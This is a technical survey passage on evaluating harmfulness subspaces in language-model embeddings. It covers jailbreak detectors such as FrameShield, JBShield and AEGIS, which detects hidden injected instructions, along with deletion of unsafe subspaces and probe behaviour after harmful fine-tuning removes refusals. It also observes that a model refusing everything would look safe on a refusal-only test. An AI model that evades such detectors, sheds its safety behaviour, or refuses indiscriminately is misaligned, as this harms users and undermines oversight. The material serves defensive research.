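Squared error gives every direction in the embedding the same weight, even though some directions affect the model's output more than others. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2 Small, where a matrix inside one layer reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything that follows. An error confined to those dimensions could be huge without changing the output.

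Small errors in a split can also matter. Dasgupta and colleagues compared groups of prompts with different meanings and found that only 1 to 2% of the squared length of the difference between groups lay in the remainder, the part of the embedding outside their meaning subspace. Swapping the remainder between prompts still changed the model's output noticeably.

The test is to put the rebuilt vector $\hat e$ in place of $e$, run the remaining layers, and compare the next-token probabilities $p$ from the original with the probabilities $q$ from the rebuilt vector. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

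$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

which is zero when the two agree exactly. If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1, and the rebuilt vector reverses these, the divergence is $0.8\log 9 \approx 1.76$. For a linear split with $W_b = I - W_h$, the sum is exactly $e$ and this test can't fail. The useful version then replaces $e$ with $b$ alone and checks that answers to harmless prompts stay the same.

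If the test replaces only one token's vector, the output may stay the same even when the new vector has lost information, because later layers can recover that information from other tokens through attention. Replacing every token's vector prevents this, but more errors add up.

The output also needs more than one measure. Punglia and colleagues edited language subspaces while Qwen2.5-7B solved mathematics problems, and checked whether each answer was correct and whether it was in the language of the question:

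| Edit | Correct | Right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten directions, half strength | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One direction, full strength | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The edit with the highest accuracy made the model worse at the task because the model often answered in another language. Only three of the 37 edits improved the combined score. The best of them, the one-direction edit, raised it by 1.6 points, but this gain needs confirming because the edit was chosen and tested on the same problems. A harm test that counted only refusals could also favor a worse model, since a model that refuses everything also refuses every harmful request.

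### Swapping one component between two prompts

Probes show what a classifier can find in a component, but not how the model responds to it. A swap tests the response by combining $h$ from one prompt with $b$ from another and running the rest of the model on the result. Replacing the Python question's $h$ with the spyware question's should make the model treat a question about stopping a process as harmful. Replacing it with the $h$ of another harmless question should change nothing.

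Donors have to come from other topics, or the test is too easy. In the four-prompt example, the orthogonal projection passes when the donor is the spyware question, because the combined vector is (1.6, 0.8), the spyware question's own embedding. When the donor is the poisoning question, the result is (0.4, 0.8) instead of (1.6, 0.8), which corresponds to one unit of topic and −0.2 units of harm. The transplant from a harmful question has made the Python question look less harmful than before, because the donor's $h$ also contained its topic.

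Both components need testing. When Dasgupta and colleagues swapped only the meaning component, the separation looked good in all nine models. They found the leak only by swapping the remainder.

A successful swap can also be misleading. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first number is disconnected, meaning that the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it weren't always zero, so only the third carries the signal.

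Now swap along the direction halfway between the first two numbers, from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

1. The hidden vectors are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1).
2. Along the chosen direction they differ by $4/\sqrt2$, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the second vector.
3. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

The swap produces the same output as replacing the input would, although it doesn't change the number that carries the signal. The difference between the two inputs comes from the disconnected number and reaches the output through the dormant one. To detect this, one can remove the disconnected part of the direction and swap again. This leaves only the dormant number, which is zero for both inputs, so the output stays at 1.

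Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to somebody, where the right answer is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train a direction so that swapping along it changes the model's answer. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared, where 100% means that no preference remains on average.

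| Swapped part | Whole direction | Without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|
| A direction inside one layer's small network | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| A direction in the layer's output vector | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Swapping everything inside that small network had an effect of −8%, so the model became slightly more confident of the right name. It would be odd for one direction to matter so much when the whole network has almost no effect. An alternative explanation is that the network contains two signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because similar directions probably exist in most such networks, and all of those networks would have to contain cancelling signals. They concede that the distinction between misleading and genuine directions is partly artificial in the three-number example, since rotating the hidden numbers turns the misleading direction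 into the genuine one.

Harmfulness splits usually work on a layer's output vector, where Makelov and colleagues think the illusion is less likely. Training the split to produce an effect when swapped raises the risk. Another check is whether the combined vector resembles any real embedding. In the example, the swap sets the second hidden number to 2, a value that no input produces.

A swap should change the intended property without changing the others. *RAVEL* (2024) is a benchmark that tests this on attributes of entities, such as whether a method can change the country a model gives for a city without changing the language. Of five families of methods tested on Llama2-7B, a version of DAS with a multi-task training objective did best. Some attributes were more entangled than others, and the separation between them emerged across the model's layers.

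A high score on this kind of benchmark doesn't rule out the illusion, because DAS is also the method that found the misleading direction in GPT-2 Small. But testing other attributes and new entities makes it harder for an accidental direction to succeed. A harmfulness version would report how often swapping $h$ changes the model's judgement of harm and how often the topic of the answer stays the same. Judgement of harm is a better target than refusal, since the two have different directions.

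### An invented audit

Suppose an embedding has four numbers. The first is 10 for prompts about security and −10 for prompts about cooking. The second is 4 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. The third also distinguishes them, but more weakly, with 0.5 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. The fourth is 1 for English and −1 for French. The test set has 400 prompts, with equal numbers for every combination of topic, harmfulness and language. Suppose also that the model uses only the third number to decide whether to refuse.

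A split puts the second number in $h$ and the first and third in $b$, and drops the fourth. The audit gives these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Variance of $h$ explained by harm and by topic | 100% and 0% |
| Variance of $b$ explained by harm and by topic | 0.06% and 99.94% |
| Squared reconstruction error, as a share of total variance | 0.95% |
| Frozen harm probe on $b$ | 50% |
| The same probe after deleting the topic number instead | 100% |
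| Retrained linear harm probe on $b$ | 100% |
| Answers in the right language from the rebuilt vector | 50% |
| Judgements that change when a harmful and a harmless prompt swap $h$ | 0% |
| Judgements that change when they swap $b$ | 100% |

A new probe detects harm in $b$ every time, even though the first five results look excellent. The components seem almost pure, the reconstruction error is under 1%, the old harm probe performs at chance, and the control suggests that the removal was specific to harm. The faint trace of harm left in $b$ accounts for only 0.0625 of a total variance of about 105, so it has little effect on $\eta^2$ or squared error.

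The number that encodes language also accounts for little of the variance, but without it half the answers fail because the model replies to everyone in English. The swaps show that harm can be detected perfectly from $h$, but that $h$ doesn't affect the model's behavior, because the number that controls refusal is in $b$.

Moving the third number to $h$ and the fourth back to $b$ fixes the split. The retrained probe's accuracy then falls to 50%, the French prompts get French answers, and swapping $h$ changes the judgement every time.

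## How well splits hold up in detection, removal and new settings

An audit covers only the prompts, topics and model used in it. In practice, people disguise their requests to get past a detector, a removal step has to handle harms missing from the training pairs, and the model may be trained further. The published tests of these conditions mostly use something closely related to a harmfulness split, such as a framing component, a subspace in an image generator's text encoder, or a linear probe.

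### How FrameShield scores a prompt

FrameShield, the jailbreak detector that Farzam and colleagues built on ReDAct, uses only the framing component. It starts from the idea that jailbreaks present their requests in ways that ordinary prompts don't. The detector therefore models ordinary framing and flags whatever departs from it:

1. Compute the framing component $v_f$ of about 1,200 benign prompts from GoalFrameBench.
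2. Find their mean $\mu$ and the directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$ in which they vary, in descending order of variance $\lambda_i$.
3. Set aside the first $r$ directions, which together explain 80% of the variance.
4. For a new prompt, measure its distance from $\mu$ along each remaining direction in standard deviations, and add up the squares:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i>r}\frac{\bigl(u_i^\top(v_f - \mu)\bigr)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

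5. Flag the prompt if $s(x)$ is above the 95th percentile for benign prompts.

Dividing by $\lambda_i$ whitens the component. If benign framing components are normally distributed, the score follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per remaining direction, and the percentile comes from that distribution.

Suppose the framing component has three directions, with variances of 16, 3 and 1 on benign prompts. The first direction explains 80% of the variance, so the score uses only the other two, and the threshold is 5.99. A prompt 3 units from the mean in the third direction scores 9 and is flagged, but one 20 units from the mean in the first direction scores 0, even though it is five standard deviations out. FrameShield therefore misses jailbreaks whose framing is extreme only in the ways that benign framings vary most.

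The threshold also depends on good estimates of the variances. With 1,200 reference prompts and a component of 400 numbers, the estimated covariance fits the reference prompts too closely, so the squared distance of a new benign prompt over all directions averages about 1.5 times what the chi-squared formula predicts. The formula's 95th percentile is only about 1.12 times its predicted average, so a detector using it as the threshold would flag most new benign prompts. This may be one reason Farzam and colleagues found detection harder with many dimensions. Setting the threshold on benign prompts not used to estimate $\mu$ and the variances avoids the problem.

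### FrameShield against JBShield

Farzam and colleagues mainly compare FrameShield with JBShield, an earlier detector that also leaves the model frozen. JBShield looks for directions in the model's hidden layers that correspond to toxic content and to jailbreak patterns. One version of FrameShield uses the model's last layer, and the other uses a layer selected from the second half of the network. To select that layer, they score 125 harmful and 125 benign prompts at each layer and choose the layer where the two average scores are furthest apart, measured in standard deviations.

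The results on GoalFrameBench, as accuracy and then F1, were:

| Model | JBShield | FrameShield, last layer | FrameShield, selected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.79 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
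| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.94 / 0.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.89 / 0.87 |

The selected-layer version is more accurate than JBShield on all eight models, averaging 0.81 against 0.67. The last-layer version averages 0.73 and is much less accurate than JBShield on Llama-2-7B. JBShield has a higher F1 than the selected-layer version on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Those are also the two models where selecting a layer gave lower accuracy than using the last one, which Farzam and colleagues attribute to ReDAct's trouble converging on some of their layers.

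Accuracy $A$ and F1 score $F$ together reveal what kind of mistakes a detector makes. The share of all test prompts that are harmful and correctly flagged is

$$\frac{F(1-A)}{2(1-F)}.$$

On Llama-2-7B, the harmful prompts that the last-layer version correctly flagged make up 49% of all test prompts, so at least that share was harmful. On Llama-3-8B, the harmless prompts that it correctly passed make up 48%. If both models saw the same prompts, about half the test set was therefore harmful. In that case, the detector caught about 68% of the harmful prompts on Llama-3-8B and flagged about 4% of the harmless ones, close to the 5% its threshold was designed to allow. On Llama-2-7B it caught 98% of the harmful prompts but also flagged roughly 80% of the harmless ones, so the threshold failed almost completely. This failure is not obvious from the accuracy of 0.58.

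Farzam and colleagues also compare the detectors on the original jailbreak prompts from which they built GoalFrameBench. On Llama-3-8B, FrameShield's last-layer version has an accuracy of 0.96 against 0.77 for JBShield, but both have an F1 of 0.86. If F1 has its usual definition, these figures imply that at most about a fifth of FrameShield's test prompts were harmful, compared with at least about two thirds of JBShield's. The two detectors can't have been tested on the same mix of prompts, so the difference in accuracy is not evidence that FrameShield is better. The figures for two other baselines, LlamaGuard and GradSafe, are consistent with a test set containing no harmless prompts.

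A more basic limitation of the main comparison is that ReDAct's training pairs, FrameShield's reference prompts and the test prompts all come from GoalFrameBench. Its framings imitate one set of jailbreaks, and real attackers use other styles. The selected-layer version also needs harmful examples to choose its layer, so it is not purely a detector of departures from benign framing.

It is also unclear whether FrameShield detects framing. Farzam and colleagues made benign prompts by replacing the goal of a harmful prompt with a benign one. Their examples include a film consultant asking how a character cheats in exams and another asking how a character protects his work from piracy. If harmful and benign prompts shared exactly the same framings, a framing component with no information about the goal would do no better than chance. FrameShield's accuracy must therefore come from framings that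 still differ between the two groups or from goal information that leaks into the framing component. The detector may work partly because of this leakage, and Farzam and colleagues accept some of it because, they say, a safety detector may depend on how goal and framing interact.

### Unfamiliar goals and unfamiliar data

To test FrameShield on new kinds of request, Farzam and colleagues divided GoalFrameBench by goal category, such as fraud, cybersecurity and misinformation. They fitted the benign reference distribution on some categories and tested on the others. These are the only results for a detector built on a trained split that bear on unfamiliar harms, and they are mixed:

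| Model | Last layer, familiar | Last layer, unfamiliar | Selected layer, familiar | Selected layer, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
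| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Farzam and colleagues read this as strong generalisation, because the gap is fairly small for most models. For the last-layer version, the average barely changes, from 0.73 to 0.72. But judging by its accuracy and F1 scores, about two thirds of the unfamiliar prompts were harmful, compared with half of the familiar ones. That change would have raised the accuracy of a detector that flagged everything by about 16 points. It explains why accuracy on Llama-2-7B rose from 0.58 to 0.69, since the detector still flagged nearly every harmless prompt.

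The selected-layer version falls from an average of 0.81 to 0.74 and loses most of its advantage. A change in the mix of classes cannot explain the fall from 0.94 to 0.65 on Qwen2.5-7B. An accuracy of 0.94 on a balanced set means that the detector was right about at least 88% of each class, so it should have scored at least 0.88 on any mix of similar prompts. Evidently, a layer that separates the calibration prompts well does not always work well for other harms.

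This was also a mild test of how the method handles unfamiliar prompts. The new prompts had new goals, but their framings came from the same source. Farzam and colleagues describe the goals as unseen during calibration, so ReDAct may still have trained on them. Ordinary probes lost far more accuracy on prompts from new sources, as in *False Sense of Security*. FrameShield has not been tested on a comparable change of source, so its smaller losses don't show that a split component generalises better than an ordinary probe.

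An alternative to selecting one layer is to let many of them vote. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, do this in AEGIS, which looks for instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document the model is going to read. The property is whether text is an instruction or ordinary information, so it isn't harmfulness, but the method would transfer. At each layer, AEGIS measures the embedding along

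$$w \propto \Sigma_I^{-1}(\mu_I - \mu_K),$$

where $\mu_I$ and $\mu_K$ are the average embeddings of instructions and of information, and $\Sigma_I$ is the covariance of the instructions. This direction favours features that all instructions share over those that vary with their wording. Each layer's threshold comes from a percentile of benign scores, and AEGIS raises an alarm when enough layers exceed theirs.

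Chen and colleagues derive a bound on the false alarm rate when layers decide by majority vote. If each of 20 layers gives a false alarm on 10% of benign inputs, and the layers err independently, the bound puts the rate for the vote below 0.2%. Independence is doubtful, because an input that looks wrong at layer 15 probably still looks wrong at layer 18. If the errors coincided completely, voting would leave the rate at 10%. Chen and colleagues report fewer than 1% false alarms on standard benign tasks, so voting may still help in practice, but the bound can't be used to estimate how much.

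### One subspace for every harm

A component must meet stricter requirements for removal than for detection, because the system goes on to use whatever is left. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) examines removal in text-to-image models, where a frozen text encoder turns the prompt into vectors that guide the image generator. Several safeguards, including SAFREE, project those vectors away from a single toxic subspace that is the same for every prompt. Such a subspace needs coverage, meaning that it contains the harmful content of prompts that were not used to build it, and selectivity, meaning that deleting it leaves benign content alone.

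The analysis uses seven categories: harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence. Each has 30 unsafe terms with matched benign ones. To build a subspace $U$ from a set of terms, Park and colleagues take the leading singular vectors of the terms' embeddings. Coverage is then the average share of an embedding's squared length that lies in the subspace,

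$$\text{Cov}(U) = \text{average of } \frac{\lVert U^\top e\rVert^2}{\lVert e\rVert^2}.$$

A subspace fitted to six harmful categories covered the seventh far less well than it covered those six, and adding more directions didn't close the gap. The categories also had little in common, with angles between their subspaces similar to those between unrelated benign categories. Groups of dog breeds, which Park and colleagues used as an example of a coherent family, were much closer together. Estimates of a single category's subspace also varied with the choice of terms, especially when there were few of them.

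Enlarging a subspace that covers too little makes it less selective. Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate unsafe terms from general benign ones. It recognised 94.5% of new unsafe terms and wrongly flagged only 3.4% of general benign terms, but it wrongly flagged 27% of benign terms from subjects close to harm, such as medical emergencies, historical conflicts and combat sports. Deleting the unsafe subspace also distorted these terms more than other benign terms, as measured by cosine similarity and by how many of their nearest neighbours they kept. Deleting a larger subspace distorted them more.

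A safeguard would have to delete a very large subspace to cover all seven categories. The unsafe terms had an effective rank (roughly, the number of directions over which they spread) of about 22 per category and 187 when pooled. Each category had 30 terms, which can spread over at most 30 directions, and the limit for all 210 terms is 210. The pooled figure is close to that limit, but the same might be true of any list of 210 varied terms. The terms don't compress into a few directions, but this doesn't show that harmfulness itself has 187 dimensions.

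Park and colleagues' subspace probably makes the trade-off worse than a well-made split would. Following existing safeguards, they built it from the embeddings of unsafe terms, not from differences between unsafe terms and their benign partners. In the four-prompt example, the two harmful embeddings are $u + v$ for spyware and $u - v$ for poisoning. These span the whole plane, so deleting their subspace deletes the topic along with the harm. Deleting the direction of the paired differences, which both equal $u$, leaves the topic in place.

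Their comparison of three edits, each using 16 dimensions, supports this explanation. Deleting a global unsafe subspace preserved benign terms least well. Using a global subspace built from unsafe–benign differences preserved them better, and choosing a difference subspace based on the prompt's category preserved them best. Paired differences therefore reduce the damage a global map does to benign terms, but don't eliminate it.

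Park and colleagues conclude that a safeguard should adapt to each prompt, and propose a method that does. (It is also called CALM, but has no connection to the whitening method of Belo and colleagues.) It compares the prompt with matched unsafe and benign phrases, and if the prompt is nearer to the unsafe side in no category, it changes nothing. Otherwise it finds the average difference $q$ between unsafe and benign phrases in the relevant category, scaled to length one. For a token vector $t$ and a safety margin $m$, the correction with one active category is

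$$t' = t - (q^\top t + m)\,q \quad\text{if } q^\top t + m > 0,$$

and $t' = t$ otherwise. This is the smallest change that brings the token to the safe side of the boundary. A fixed $W_b$ removes the harm reading from every input, including harmless ones with a low or negative reading, whereas this correction acts only on high readings. But the decision about which prompts to correct is itself a detection problem. A question about a boxing match that resembles the unsafe phrases would still lose part of its meaning.

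These results come from short terms in text encoders for image models, and may not carry over to requests in a chat model. Similar side effects appear in language models. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) reports that steering a model (adding a direction to its vectors) to change one category of behaviour can affect others, because behaviours share subspaces. This is compatible with the weak overlap between categories that Park and colleagues found, since a small overlap can be enough for steering to cause side effects but too little for deleting one category's direction to remove another's. If the harm directions for two categories have a cosine of 0.3, deleting one removes only 9% of the other's squared length, but steering by 10 units along one still moves the model's vectors 3 units along the other.

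### When the model changes

A split is made for one frozen model, but developers keep training their models. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, studied an extreme case in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. They trained a linear probe to separate harmful from benign prompts in the original model, then applied it unchanged to the same prompts in the fine-tuned model.

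In Llama-3.1-8B, the old probe's AUROC stayed between 0.892 and 0.997 across 24 combinations of settings. The model no longer refused, but it still represented the difference between harmful and benign prompts in nearly the same direction as before. This is strong evidence that harm can remain readable after refusal is gone, which is encouraging for a harmful component trained on harm labels.

Across six models fine-tuned on a hundred harmful examples, the old probe's AUROC ranged more widely, from 0.750 to 0.995. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.834 to 0.846 on the same task. The probe scored higher in 67 of 72 cases, but part of the separation clearly comes from vocabulary. The comparison also favours the probe, because Lee and colleagues tested it on its training prompts but tested the word-count classifier on unseen ones. On held-out prompts in the original Llama model,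 the probe scored 0.958 to 0.973, which is a fairer figure to compare with the word-count results.

Ordinary pretraining seems to be enough for a model to tell harmful text from benign. Three base models without safety training gave an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, nearly as high as the 0.946 to 0.976 of the safety-trained models derived from them. The harmful component may therefore be more durable than the behaviour it is meant to protect.

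The old threshold classified between 50% and 95% of prompts correctly, and 60% or less in 49 of the 72 cases. As with a frozen probe after a deletion, a shift in every score can leave all prompts on one side of the threshold. This doesn't lower AUROC, because harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell as scores shifted further, with a rank correlation of −0.80.

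If fine-tuning adds the same vector $c$ to every embedding, every harmful component in a linear split shifts by $W_h c$. Differences between prompts don't change, so a check that depends only on those differences, such as the invariance loss, would not detect the shift.

Benign prompts alone are enough to measure such a shift and choose a new threshold. When Lee and colleagues did this on four of the models, accuracy ranged from 45% to 97%. The test had 200 harmful prompts and 100 benign ones, so labelling everything harmful would have scored 67%, and the new threshold sometimes did much worse. This is probably because fine-tuning can also bring harmful and benign scores closer together. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with averages one standard deviation apart, the AUROC is 0.76, near the bottom of the observed range. A threshold that allows 5% false alarms would then catch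 only 26% of harmful prompts, for an overall accuracy of 49%. After any further training, a detector therefore needs a new test on harmful prompts as well as a new threshold.

### Four experiments against a safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, argue that models have no linear subspace specific to safety. Three of their four experiments concern weights. They used five models from the Llama and Qwen families and began with the alignment update, the difference between a base model's weights and those of its safety-trained version. The subspace spanned by the update's leading singular vectors is the obvious candidate for a safety subspace, and some defences against harmful fine-tuning rely on it.

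To test whether this subspace is special, they fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful answers. They kept only the part of each update that lay in the candidate subspace. As controls, they instead kept the part that lay in randomly chosen alignment directions or in completely random directions. The share of the update they kept was about the same for all three sets of directions and for both kinds of training, so harmful updates were not concentrated in the candidate subspace.

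The effects on behaviour were different. These are the results for Llama-2-7B with half of the directions kept, where accuracy refers to school mathematics and a grader model rated harmfulness from 1 to 5:

| Weights | Accuracy after mathematics training | Harmfulness after harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, no update | 0.20 | 1.74 |
| Whole update | 0.30 | 3.41 |
| Part in the top alignment directions | 0.26 | 2.61 |
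| Part in randomly chosen alignment directions | 0.25 | 2.09 |
| Part in random directions | 0.25 | 2.15 |

The top alignment directions made both harmful training and mathematics training more effective. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect in these directions, and that they have no particular connection to safety. Their results support a weaker conclusion, that the directions aren't exclusive to safety but in some models matter more for harmful training than for mathematics. In this model, the top directions gave 60% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 50% for the controls, and 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 21 to 25% for the controls. Qwen-2.5-3B shows a similar pattern, while in Llama-3.2-1B the two boosts are about equal.

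Ponkshe and colleagues next tested removal by mixing harmful examples into the mathematics training data and deleting the candidate subspace from the resulting update. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together, whereas harmfulness would have fallen faster if the subspace had held the harmful part. Deleting the top alignment directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as deleting random directions, but it reduced mathematical ability more. The models' scores on a general knowledge test stayed level, and the models rarely refused safe prompts, so neither a general loss of ability nor excessive refusal explains the result.

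A safety subspace might still exist somewhere else, so they also compared the updates directly. For two matrices, let the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be the leading left singular vectors, $k_1$ and $k_2$ of them. The overlap is

$$\text{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)},$$

which is 0 if the two subspaces are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. Alignment and harmful training push safety in opposite directions, so if safety had its own subspace, their updates should overlap most. They never did, in any layer of any model. The updates from mathematics and harmful training overlapped more.

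In the remaining experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues studied activations, the vectors that a model computes for an input, which include the embeddings in a split. They gave each model 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets, BeaverTails and ToxiGen. They recorded the vector of the last generated token and used the same formula to measure the overlap between datasets. Harmful and mathematical prompts overlapped more than chance would predict, and sometimes more than the two harmful datasets overlapped with each other. The researchers conclude that harmful prompts don't activate a region of their own.

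### What the overlap means for a frozen embedding

The weight experiments provide little evidence on whether a frozen embedding can be split. Fine-tuning adds a matrix $\Delta$ to a layer's weights, which changes the layer's output for an input $x$ by $\Delta x$. Suppose mathematics training adds $\Delta_1 = ua^\top$ and harmful training adds $\Delta_2 = ub^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are at right angles. Both updates change the output only along $u$, so their left singular vectors are identical and their overlap is 1. But the first change depends only on the input's component along $a$ and the second only on its component along $b$, so the inputs are perfectly separable even though the updates appear completely entangled.

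The results matter for methods that edit weights, such as deleting a toxic subspace from a model's matrices, and for any attempt to protect a model's safety by shielding a few directions from later training. A map that sits outside the model and changes no weights does not depend on the alignment update being separable.

The activation experiment is closer to the subject, but overlap in variation doesn't measure separability. Suppose two harmless prompts have embeddings $(10, -1)$ and $(-10, -1)$, and two harmful ones have $(10, 1)$ and $(-10, 1)$. The first number records topic and accounts for 99% of the squared length in each group. Both groups therefore have the same leading direction, and with one direction per group the overlap is 1, the maximum. The sign of the second number still separates harmful from harmless perfectly, and $h$ could keep that number while $b$ keeps the first.

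Something like this probably happens in real models, since the main harm direction is nearly at right angles to the direction of greatest benign variation and the overlap measure would largely miss it. Ponkshe and colleagues fitted no probe, so their experiment does not establish their conclusion that safety "is not linearly separable". Lee and colleagues' probes separated harmful from benign prompts well in models from the same two families.

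The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. In an appendix, Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a given model's safety behaviour can be highly sensitive to changes along certain directions, and say their claims are compatible with successful steering. They reject the stronger claim that there is a small, stable subspace that encodes only safety, survives further training and can be edited without affecting anything else.

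Evidence from fine-tuned models partly supports the idea that the separation is stable. The harm direction from before fine-tuning usually still ranked prompts correctly, even though the scores along it had shifted. However, the same models had stopped refusing, so a harm signal that a probe can still read does not imply that the model will still behave safely.

The evidence on editing without side effects favours Ponkshe and colleagues. Park and colleagues could not delete unsafe content broadly without distorting medical emergencies and combat sports, and a classifier's success at recognising unsafe terms did not prevent this. A sharper test for language models would be to fit a split on matched pairs, delete $h$, and measure both what a retrained probe can detect in $b$ and how well the model still answers harmless questions on sensitive topics. Repeating the test with the same maps on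 a fine-tuned copy of the model would show whether the separation survives fine-tuning.
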